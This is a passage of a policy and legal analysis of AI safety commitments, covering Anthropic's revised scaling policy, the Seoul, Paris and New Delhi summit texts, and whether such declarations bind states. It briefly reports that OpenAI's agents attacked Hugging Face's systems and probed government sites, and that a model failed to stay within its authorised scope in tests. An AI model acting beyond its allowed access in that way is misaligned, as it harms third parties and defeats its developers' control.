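Anthropic had been the first company to publish a framework, in September 2023. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that general commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

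Anthropic argues in the policy that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic does not promise to wait if a rival with weak safeguards is level or ahead.

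In Paragraph IV, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The paragraph makes no exception based on what competitors do. On a plain reading, Anthropic's new policy allows something the company promised at Seoul not to do.

Anthropic has two possible defences. It could base its thresholds on how much risk its model adds to the risk rivals have already created, since the commitments allow thresholds to reflect "other relevant risk factors". A model that adds little would then stay below the threshold even if the total danger was very high. Anthropic could also rely on the clause that lets approaches evolve. That clause applies to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which, read literally, includes the promise to stop in paragraph IV.

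The second defence is probably correct on the wording, which would mean the promise was not firm. If a company can revise paragraph IV by publishing its reasons, it promised only to stop or to explain why it no longer intends to. Anthropic did explain at length. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause alone while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. It had therefore changed what it might do in future, but had not released a model that its old policy would have stopped.

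Anthropic does not mention Seoul in the introduction, where it explains the change. Nor do Williams and Freund, who analyse the new policy in detail. This suggests that the commitments carried little weight in the debate, because if they had been a binding promise to the British and Korean governments, critics would have raised that objection first.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse. But they had never thought a pause likely. They point out that the second version of the policy, published in October 2024, five months after Seoul, already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same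 threshold without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they value its new reports on overall risk.

Their point about honesty is persuasive for Anthropic but less reassuring about the Seoul commitments, whose main value was getting competitors to make the same promise. If every company stops only when the others do, somebody has to check what the others are doing, and the commitments don't assign anyone to do that.

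In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published grades from seven outside reviewers. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained both halves of paragraph IV in METR's comparison. The panel included several prominent critics of the industry, so its grades are open to argument.

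Mistral, which failed the same assessment, objected that the approach penalises open models. It argued that its customers can build in whatever controls they need, and that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint about concentrated power is fair, and it also applies to the Seoul commitments, under which each company decides for itself. But in making it, Mistral did not explain how a developer could keep a dangerous model below a threshold after giving others control over its safeguards.

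OpenAI's conduct later that summer suggests the opposite. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its latest models' training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it announced a wider pause, which the Associated Press covered in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters then reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

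These decisions resemble what paragraph IV describes, since a company held back models until it had better safeguards. They also weaken the claim that no developer can slow down alone, although a two-week pause sets a company back much less than a two-year one. But the reported reasons were security incidents and poor test results, and none of them depends on a promise made at Seoul. OpenAI's own framework, as METR quotes it, also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's systems has plenty of reasons to stop, including its reputation and possible lawsuits, and would probably have stopped without the Seoul text.

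### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments have a similar name to the companies' Seoul commitments but cover a different subject. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the two voluntary commitments at the February 2026 summit, with global AI companies and Indian ones such as Sarvam taking part.

The first commitment is titled "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage". Participants are to generate evidence that helps governments make policy, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The minister had jobs in mind, among other subjects. The second covers testing in underrepresented languages and the settings where people use the models. In Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, Vaishnaw presents the pair as part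 of a Global South-led approach to AI governance that balances innovation with equity.

Fortune (2026) described them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", which overstates how much they address safety. Testing in more languages can improve safety, for example by showing that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Bengali. But according to the published accounts, neither commitment mentions severe or intolerable risk, thresholds, or any circumstances in which a company would withhold a model. The accounts also mention no new deadline for the eight companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but still had no framework for severe risks in December 2025.

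## The Paris and New Delhi texts, which name no catastrophe

Governments had already stopped writing about severe risks when AI companies left them out of their New Delhi commitments. The words "catastrophic", "severe" and "frontier" appear in neither the Paris Statement of February 2025 nor the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. Both texts contain so little about danger that a reader can examine nearly all of it word by word and trace some of it back through the drafts.

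### The Paris Statement and its one risk

In the final version of the Paris Statement, published by the Élysée, most of the language on danger is in the fifth of six numbered paragraphs. There the participants write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for furthering cooperation on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments from those summits. They also promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only use of the word "risks" in the Statement, and to continue working on transparency.

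Information integrity usually means that people can rely on the information they come across. Deepfakes and fabricated news threaten it. The Bletchley governments raised concerns about disinformation, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Only the concern about disinformation remains in the Paris text, and it is the hardest of the three to connect to a catastrophe, because false information rarely kills large numbers of people.

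The capitals in "Trust and Safety" may indicate what the drafters had in mind. Internet companies use this name for the departments that deal with fraud, harassment and false content, and on this reading the paragraph is mainly about what people see online. Transformer reported that a leaked plan for an AI foundation that the organisers hoped to set up at the summit also listed "trust and safety tooling", next to a scheme for media outlets to negotiate collectively with AI companies. But the participants also commend progress on "AI safety", a term that had covered engineered pathogens and loss of control at Bletchley, so a government can read the paragraph in either sense.

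The participants in Paris wanted to avoid market concentration and learn more about AI's effects on jobs, and they discussed its energy use. They also stressed the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" between countries, whereas the governments at Bletchley had applied the word "urgent" to understanding the risks of frontier AI.

Safety comes up once more, in the fourth paragraph, first in a list of questions for a "global reflection" on AI. The list also includes sustainable development, gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. A government could discuss engineered pandemics under safety, but the other governments have not said that they consider the subject pressing.

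### The Paris drafts

At least one earlier draft of the Paris text went further on safety. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that participants had originally committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final version they only "note" those commitments. Hersey also found that the final text dropped its mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

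The monitoring clause would have had immediate consequences, because only about eleven of the twenty companies behind the Seoul commitments had published their safety frameworks by the Paris deadline. Governments committed to clear monitoring would have had to find out which companies had not published, and probably to name them. The omission of the institutes is odd partly because the American government had presented their network's first meeting as a step towards Paris.

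Both changes appear in Transformer's leaked draft of 30 January 2025, which has "we note" and does not mention the institutes. Its paragraph on trust and safety is identical to those in the Council of the EU's copy of 7 February and the final text. The wording on risk was therefore settled at least twelve days before the summit closed.

It is unclear whether Donald Trump's administration was behind the cuts. He returned to the White House on 20 January, but the draft with the monitoring clause is undated, so the drafters may have removed the clause before or after that date. Hersey's *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (2025) describes drafts that also had lower ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. Such broad weakening looks like the usual effect of asking dozens of governments to agree, although someone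 may have pressed for weaker safety language in particular.

Very little changed after 30 January. The sentence about "a mapping" of AI governance was in the 7 February version but not in the 30 January draft, and it was gone by 11 February. The 30 January draft and the final text share a sentence in which the participants take note of discussions elsewhere. The last-minute change therefore restored older wording, and is weaker evidence of late bargaining than it seems from the last two versions alone. The other late additions were footnotes, including one listing the nine founding members of a platform for public-interest AI.

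None of the known drafts mentions catastrophic or severe harm. Hersey was writing about cuts to the safety passages, so he would very likely have mentioned the removal of such a striking word if it had been in the draft he saw. The Bletchley warning was probably absent from the drafts of the Paris Statement from the start, rather than removed during negotiations.

### The British refusal

On the day the summit closed, a British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the Statement but did not sign it because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords, repeated both reasons in almost the same words. She pointed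 out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Britain's complaint about national security is accurate, though limited. The word "security" does not appear in the Paris Statement, and a footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI. If Britain's explanation is true, it did not sign because the other governments had written too little about danger.

However, national security and catastrophic harm overlap only partly. A terrorist who uses an AI model to make a pathogen threatens national security and could cause a catastrophe. A spy who uses AI to read another government's mail threatens only national security. An accidental loss of control over AI could be catastrophic even with no enemy involved. The British government did not publicly ask for the Bletchley sentence to be restored.

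Britain may also have had other objections. PYMNTS, drawing on Reuters, cites a British government source who was concerned about specific language that Britain could not get changed. That would be an objection to wording in the Statement, whereas the official explanation concerns omissions. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the decision because it had doubts about the environmental passages and wanted to stay close to American partners.

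Many people suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, but Downing Street told the BBC "This isn't about the US". A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Reuters only a general reason, saying that Britain would sign up to initiatives only if they were "in the UK's national interest".

### The American refusal

The United States said even less. Reuters reported that it did not immediately explain why it had stayed out, and it seems not to have given a formal explanation since. The best public evidence of its reasons is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit.

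Vance said his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which he associated with an earlier summit. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and promised that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship". The speech shows the administration's view of regulation and the earlier summits, but it is less useful for explaining the refusal to sign. The Paris declaration proposed no regulation and contained much less about AI danger than the declaration the American government had accepted at Bletchley under President Biden.

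Press reports and analysts point to other passages. CSIS wrote that the Americans "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at references to inclusivity and diversity. PYMNTS cited a source close to the organisers who had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation. Neither account is official, but the first fits Transformer's prediction before the summit that the obstacle would be the leaked draft's focus on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, read the draft and told Transformer that endorsing something like it would not be in the new administration's interests. He added that if the Americans declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too.

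The Statement's only mention of risk, which concerns "information integrity", may also have helped to keep the United States out, although this is a guess. Governments that want to protect information integrity often do so by acting against disinformation, and an administration worried about censorship could easily read the phrase as a threat. The Bletchley summit had been about a different kind of risk.

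### The hosts' reasons for a wider agenda

Belief partly explains why catastrophic harm was left out. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for the Paris summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and claimed that there was "no evidence" for them, according to Transformer. The experts' scientific report had already made that claim contestable, and the Hugging Face incident would make it even harder to defend.

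Macron and Bouverot also made a positive case, opening the summit by stressing the need for inclusivity and consensus in AI development, as New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports. Unlike Vance, Macron supported rules, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and co-chair of the Paris summit, did mention the fear that machines might surpass people. According to Hersey, he answered that "no one holds the key to our collective future" except human beings, and that this sense of responsibility should guide them. He also wanted to "democratize technology and create people-centric applications". A year later, in his inaugural address as host in New Delhi, he said that AI becomes "a disruption" if it is directionless and "a solution" if people find the right direction for it, according to DW.

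Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, spoke of AI's benefits first, as the Declaration does. According to Global Government Forum, he said that once people "honestly harness the benefits of AI", they must also find "collective solutions for mitigating risks", with "human safety and dignity" at the heart of AI. He evidently had no objection to the words "risks" and "safety", although neither is in the text his government brought to the summit.

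The wider agenda has much in its favour. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, raises some of the questions that the earlier summits had not put first, including how AI can reach people whom existing technology has served badly, and who controls the computing power and data that any country needs to develop it. A government whose citizens have little access to AI may reasonably find these questions more pressing than the behaviour of a Californian company's unreleased model.

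The hosts' wish to cover energy, jobs and access explains why they added subjects, but it doesn't fully explain why they dropped catastrophic harm. The Bletchley governments warned of catastrophe in a single sentence, and a similar sentence would have fitted in the passage on safety or security in each of the later texts. The subject also came up in New Delhi. According to the think tank IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away", and he suggested an international body for AI modelled on the nuclear watchdog, the IAEA.

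### From "risks" to "security aspects"

The final copy of the New Delhi Declaration, on the website of India's foreign ministry (AI Impact Summit, 2026), does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "safe", "safety", "danger" or "threat". Its list of endorsers has grown to 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

The table compares the two texts, counting titles and headings.

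| Word | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| "risk" or "risks" | 1 | 0 |
| "harm" | 0 | 0 |
| "safe" | 2 | 0 |
| "safety" | 4 | 0 |
| "secure" or "security" | 2 | 4 |
| "inclusive" | 5 | 0 |
| "governance" | 5 | 0 |
| "voluntary" | 1 | 10 |

A government can describe a danger without calling it one, so word counts are a crude measure. The New Delhi text comes closest to such a description under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the participants note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, of industry-led voluntary measures, of technical solutions, and of policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

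The clause closely resembles one in the Bletchley Declaration, which affirms, straight after its sentence on catastrophic harm, that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them is "especially urgent". The New Delhi Declaration may borrow from that passage or use a stock phrase from elsewhere. IAPS thinks much of its language comes from UN resolutions.

Whatever its origin, the later clause is weaker in almost every part. It refers to "aspects", which can be good, bad or neutral, rather than "risks", which are bad by definition. "These" risks were the ones the governments had just described, including catastrophic harm, but no description precedes the "security aspects". The later clause also lacks the earlier urgency, though "remains important" does imply that the work had been important before and should continue. This is perhaps the only trace of Bletchley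 in the Declaration.

It is also unclear what "security aspects" covers. If a hacker tampers with the AI model that a hospital uses to read scans, that is a failure of security in AI systems, which the participants mention a few words later. If a terrorist uses a model that is working as intended to design a toxin, the public is in danger even though nobody has breached the system's security. "Potential security aspects" is vague enough to include the second case, and must include it to cover any of the severe risks that ministers described at Seoul. But a government could also read the clause as covering only hacking.

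The New Delhi Declaration also uses "potential" differently from the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments wrote that "there is potential for" catastrophic harm. Four of the word's five uses in the New Delhi text refer to good that AI could do, such as helping scientists and uplifting "all sections of society", and the other is in the clause on security.

Several accounts of the Declaration give safety more prominence than its text does. Vaishnaw told reporters that "safety and trust are at the centre", according to the Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. The American trade publication MeriTalk described a global shift towards "voluntary safety measures". An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) described a cautious tone on AI safety risks, from misinformation to "devastating new pathogens",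 and then quoted the clause on security aspects. AFP supplied those examples and the participants mentioned neither, but a reader could easily believe that the 86 countries had warned of such pathogens.

### Who changed the New Delhi wording

India had used the word "safe" earlier. Singh and colleagues point out that the working group that prepared this part of the summit was called "Safe and Trusted AI", while the heading in the Declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". One of the summit's products, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices for making AI trustworthy, was also renamed. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the collection's planned name changed from "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations.

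Someone evidently cared enough about the name to have it changed, even though the new one need not affect what goes into the collection. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, would be equally useful under either name.

DGA Group attributes such changes to "external pressure", but cites no source and names no country. It also notes that "inclusivity" was central to Modi's speech and is missing from the Declaration. The United States is the obvious candidate, but no document shows that it asked for either change. Its government had reportedly objected to the language of inclusivity in Paris and had spoken dismissively of AI safety. In June 2025 it had also renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though Britain had also removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

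According to DGA Group, the EU endorsed the Declaration but reportedly withheld its support from some of the summit's initiatives because it thought they duplicated the United Nations' work.

The drafts narrow down the timing. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January, recorded that the European Commission had not yet begun its talks on a declaration. By 10 February, the Council was circulating a "revised" draft that already had the new heading, the Trusted AI Commons and the clause on security aspects. The clause has identical wording in the 13 February copy, the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), and in the final text.

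The label "revised" implies at least one earlier version, but none seems to be public. An earlier version could have contained the word "safety" or even a passage on risks. The history of the New Delhi wording is less certain than that of the Paris Statement, because a reporter saw a Paris draft from before the main cuts.

On 20 February, Vaishnaw said the Declaration's release had been delayed by a day because the Indian government was "just trying to maximise the number" of endorsers; it had passed 70, and he hoped it would cross 80 (The Straits Times' *AI summit statement delayed a day to ‘maximise’ signatories*). The extra day brought in more names, but the wording had barely changed since 10 February. Still, a host who wants as many endorsers as possible has a reason to avoid contentious phrases from the start, and "AI safety" had become contentious by 2026.

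### Why the two governments endorsed New Delhi

On the Friday of the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day, the United States appeared among the Declaration's endorsers.

The United States could endorse the New Delhi Declaration without contradicting itself, because the word "governance" never appears in it. The features of the Paris Statement to which the Americans reportedly objected are also missing, including the references to inclusivity, diversity and UN processes. The participants instead repeatedly describe initiatives as voluntary, respect "national sovereignty" and recognise the role of industry. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes that Washington may be willing to support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global structures. Amba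 Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, thought the American endorsement showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

The Declaration is loose enough to suit governments with opposite aims. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) links the EU's endorsement to "strengthening global AI governance", which Kratsios rejected.

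Besides the wording, the Americans had diplomatic and commercial reasons to accept the text. During the summit they signed a bilateral declaration with India on a pro-business approach to AI, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. American companies announced large investments in the country. The host's main text contained little to object to, and refusing it in the same week would have been awkward.

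The United States' decisions to stay out of the Paris Statement and accept the New Delhi text are easier to explain by the language on governance and inclusion than by the language on risk. The Paris Statement contained hardly any risk wording to object to. The United States might still have refused the New Delhi text if it had warned of catastrophe, and the disappearance of the "AI Safety Commons" is weak evidence of this. But too much changed between Paris and New Delhi to isolate the effect of any one phrase.

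Britain's decision is harder to reconcile with the reasons it gave in Paris. The New Delhi Declaration, unlike the Paris Statement, contains the word "security", but noting that it is important to understand "potential security aspects" does not address any harder question about national security. If Britain stayed out in 2025 because the text said too little on the subject, it should have stayed out in 2026 for the same reason. The British government does not seem to have explained the difference.

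The most charitable explanation is that Britain objected mainly to an unclear commitment on global governance, and that the missing passages on national security were a secondary reason. In Paris, the participants had reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, and to align existing efforts. A government might refuse to endorse such plans until it knew how they would work. The New Delhi text contains no such plans, so there was nothing to clarify.

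A less charitable explanation is that Britain stayed close to the United States on both occasions. Two independent decisions would also fit the outcomes, however, and Downing Street denied the connection the first time. CSIS thought the two governments had "very different reasons" in Paris.

These governments did not have to decide whether to accept a warning of catastrophe in Paris or New Delhi, because no known draft of either text contained anything similar. Britain had written such a warning into the Bletchley Declaration, and the Biden administration had endorsed it, but the Trump administration has never had to accept or refuse one at these summits.

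## What a summit declaration commits a state to

None of the summit texts, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris Statement, creates legal obligations, so Britain and the United States avoided none by not joining the Paris Statement. But a text can be called a "declaration" and still be legally binding. It can bind a state as firmly as a treaty if the states that made it intended it to, and lawyers have to determine that intent from the text and its history.

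### How lawyers tell a binding text from a political one

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A text headed "minutes" or "joint communiqué" can therefore be a treaty. The definition includes no test for whether international law governs a particular text, and the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, has dealt with that question case by case.

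In 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and announced in an unsigned communiqué that the International Court of Justice should settle their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Greece then brought the case alone, and Turkey denied having agreed to that. The Court ruled in 1978 that a communiqué could be a binding agreement, but that in this one the leaders had not unconditionally agreed to let either country bring the case alone. It looked mainly at the words and the circumstances in which the leaders had chosen them, according to Forteau's *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025), a study for the International Law Commission.

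By contrast, the Court held in 1994 that Bahrain was bound by minutes its foreign minister had signed in December 1990 after meeting his counterparts from Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The minister later maintained that he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement. The Court reasoned that the minutes listed commitments and did not merely record a discussion, and it saw no need to ask what the ministers might have intended. Forteau thinks it was ruling out only intentions that a state announces afterwards.

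A state can bind itself without an agreement. Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and during 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that these tests would end after that year's series. The International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself because it had spoken publicly and intended to take on an obligation. Nobody had to accept the promise or offer anything in return. The Court added that it would read such statements narrowly when they restrict a state's freedom to act.

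By 2018 intention was central to the Court's test. Bolivia argued that decades of Chilean statements had obliged Chile to negotiate over access to the Pacific. The Court examined the terms and subject of each document, and the conditions of the negotiations, for an intention to take on a legal duty. It found none, and it did not accept that the statements together created an obligation that none of them contained individually.

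The International Law Commission is now turning such rulings into guidance for governments. In June 2026 its drafting committee presented five provisional conclusions, which *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (Fife, 2026) explains. The conclusions define a non-binding agreement as a written one that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For example, a judge may use a non-binding text to help interpret a treaty.

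Under the same conclusions, a clause calling the agreement non-binding is "normally sufficient" to establish that it is. Some committee members wanted such a clause to create a presumption, but others objected that the rest of the text might contradict it. Without such a clause, the reader has to weigh all the evidence together.

### No disclaimer, but plenty of evidence

None of the governments' summit texts states that it is non-binding. The New Delhi Declaration comes closest. The AI Impact Summit's copy uses "voluntary and non-binding" three times, but the phrase describes the summit's products, such as a charter on access to AI and a collection of tools for testing it. Whether the texts are binding therefore has to be determined from other evidence.

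Foreign ministries choose their words to show whether a text is binding. Forteau quotes Malaysia's account of its drafting practice, in which "shall" marks an obligation and "will" or "may" does not. Malaysia keeps "agree" for binding texts and uses "accept" or "decide" in non-binding ones. Portugal makes nearly the same distinction, and writes "signatories" where a treaty would have "parties". None of the summit texts contains "shall" or "agree". Malaysia warns that other states may understand these words differently, so their absence is good evidence, but not proof, that the texts are non-binding.

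The texts also lack the provisions that treaties usually have on ratification, entry into force and settling disputes. Within a year of Bletchley, some of the same governments showed that they could agree on an AI treaty. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed it that day. The convention sets out what each party "shall" do and how many ratifications it needs before it takes effect.

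How an endorser handled a text internally is also evidence of whether it was meant to be binding. The Council of the EU headed its notice on the Paris Statement "Approval of an NBI", EU shorthand for a non-binding instrument. One endorser's label doesn't prove what all of them intended, but it would be strange for the EU to use it if the other governments thought they were making a treaty.

The case for reading the Bletchley Declaration as legally binding is weaker than one an arbitral tribunal rejected in the dispute between the Philippines and China over the South China Sea. A lawyer could point out that the governments at Bletchley used the word "resolve" four times, which sounds like a promise, and that the UK government later wrote that New Zealand had "joined the commitment" to the Declaration, much as a state joins a treaty.

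That case involved a 2002 declaration by China and the countries of South-East Asia. It was a formal, signed document in which the states, referred to as "Parties", "undertake" to resolve their disputes peacefully. The tribunal still found it non-binding, because in most of the text the states merely reaffirmed existing duties or described what they might do, and documents from the time showed that the drafters had not intended to create new obligations. The Bletchley Declaration has fewer features of a treaty. The tribunal also rejected China's argument that a series of joint statements reinforced one another until they became binding. By that reasoning, governments could repeat their support for AI safety at many summits without acquiring a legal duty to provide it.

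The International Court of Justice's ruling on French nuclear tests suggests that a state could also bind itself at a summit through a promise that one leader makes alone. Nothing in the summit texts is specific enough to count as such a promise. The Court has also been reluctant to extend the ruling. In 1986 it refused to hold Mali to a remark its president had made about a border dispute with Burkina Faso, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement. The governments at Bletchley could have done so too.

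### What each verb promises

Since the texts create no legal duties, they differ in what the governments said they would do. Diplomats signal this mainly through the operative verb, which states what "we" are doing in a clause. These verbs have no official ranking, so the table below orders them by ordinary usage. The last column gives a question that a critic could fairly ask an endorser later.

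| Operative verb, strongest promise first | Example | Question for an endorser |
|---|---|---|
| "resolve to", "are committed to" | Bletchley: "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier AI | Have you done it? |
| "will" | Paris: "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | Are you doing it? |
| "plan to", "intend to", "aim to" | Seoul ministers: "plan to collaborate" on thresholds | Did you try? |
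| "affirm", "support", "call for" | Bletchley: "affirm" that AI should be safe | Is this still your position? |
| "recognise", "acknowledge" | Seoul ministers: "recognize" that models evading oversight could pose severe risks | Do you still accept this? |
| "note", "take note of" | Paris: "note" the companies' voluntary commitments | Did you know about it? |
| None | Bletchley: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Is it true? |

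The Bletchley sentence on catastrophe ranks last as a commitment because it promises nothing, but it is a stronger statement of belief than that ranking suggests. The governments stated directly that there is potential for catastrophic harm, whereas they only "note the potential" for unforeseen risks from deceptive content. A state that endorsed the declaration therefore can't say that it was only acknowledging other people's concerns.

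The next paragraph of the Declaration contains the firmest promise about the same danger. On the specific risks of frontier AI, the governments "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation", and to broaden it to more countries, in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". "Resolve" expresses a decision about their own conduct, so inaction would be hard to reconcile with it. But they resolved only to cooperate towards these ends, and a government can do so sincerely for years without achieving any of them.

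At Seoul, ministers mostly used firm verbs for subjects other than safety. In the Australian government's copy of the Ministerial Statement, they "are committed to" something four times, always on innovation or inclusivity, such as access to AI resources for small firms. In the part on safety they mostly "recognize" and "acknowledge", and their strongest verb is "plan", used for sharing good practices and test data among safety institutes. At the end of the statement they "resolve" to work together on future scientific reports about AI risk. They only "plan" to collaborate on thresholds for severe risks.

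In one sentence of the Council of the EU's copy of the Paris Statement, the participants "commend" the two earlier summits but only "note" the companies' voluntary commitments. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "notes" and "takes note of" are neutral terms, expressing neither approval nor disapproval. By that standard, a government could endorse the Paris Statement even if it thought the companies' commitments were worthless or should never have been made. The strongest commitment in Paris concerned institutions, as the participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI.

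The New Delhi Declaration, from the AI Impact Summit, uses "take note" six times, always for one of the summit's own products. Participants acknowledged the charter on access to AI, for example, without agreeing to follow it. Near the end they used a strong verb, saying they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI", but the object is so vague that it is difficult to imagine what a government would have to do to break the commitment. It would be easier to hold a government to a weaker verb with a precise object, such as a plan to publish a test by a certain date.

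### What "as appropriate" and "national circumstances" take away

"As appropriate" occurs three times in the Bletchley Declaration and "where appropriate" twice. Each use leaves a decision to the government concerned. In "identify, understand and as appropriate act", the phrase applies only to the last verb. The governments therefore accepted without reservation that they should find out about the risks, but each kept the right to decide whether to act on the findings. A government would still comply with the clause if it studied a dangerous model, understood how the model could help a terrorist, and concluded that regulation would cost too much.

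The governments intend to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", while recognising that their approaches may differ with "national circumstances" and "applicable legal frameworks". Each government is supposed to have a policy, but these qualifications make it impossible to say what the policy should contain.

The Declaration lets each country build a policy that suits its national circumstances, and it gives no standard by which one country can call another's policy inadequate. Suppose one country requires an independent test before companies release any frontier model, while another asks its companies to test their own models if they think it would help. The first might complain that the second is endangering everyone. The second can answer that its constitution limits regulation, or that it has only two AI companies and knows them both well.

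The Bletchley Declaration commits states to almost nothing on classifying risk. It says national approaches "could include making, where appropriate, classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances". A government may skip the classification because the Declaration only suggests it, or because it finds it inappropriate. If it does classify the risks, it may use categories that no other country shares, so the provision can't produce a common scale of danger.

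These qualifying phrases sometimes have good reasons behind them. When the governments met at Bletchley, nobody knew which measures would work, and a country with no AI developers has little use for a licensing system. China, the United States and the EU have very different laws on AI and could hardly have endorsed the same paragraph without the qualifications. In the Australian government's copy of the Seoul texts, the leaders' annex is qualified in the same way, with joint scientific assessments to guide and align national policies "where appropriate". But the qualifications also mean that nobody outside a government can show that it has failed to do what it agreed to.

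### A state that does nothing and a state that changes its mind

Suppose a country endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 but has since funded no research and adopted no policy on frontier AI, and has sent no officials to the later meetings.

A country that ignores a summit declaration breaks no law by doing so. If it ignored a treaty, the other parties could demand that it comply and make good any damage, and in some cases they could suspend their own obligations in response. With a declaration, other states can only complain or be less friendly in other matters, which they were already free to do.

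A state that signs the declaration but never takes part in the cooperation has still fallen short of what it said it would do. The phrase "as appropriate" excuses its failure to act on the risks, but does not apply to the resolution to "intensify and sustain our cooperation". Sending one expert to an international panel, or one official to one meeting a year, would probably be enough to meet that commitment. The failure could easily go unnoticed, because the governments resolved to cooperate as a group. If the other 27 countries and the EU keep meeting, the cooperation continues, and few people will check who was absent.

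Suppose a country took part in all four summits, and after an election its new government announces that AI could never cause a catastrophe and that the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm was hysteria.

A state that no longer holds the view expressed in the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm breaches no law and breaks no promise. The sentence recorded what the governments believed in November 2023, and no clause requires them to keep believing it. Nor should one, because governments ought to change their views when the evidence changes. International law sometimes stops a state from going back on a statement if another state has relied on it and suffered as a result, but it is hard to think of a government that has relied on another government's opinion of AI in this way.

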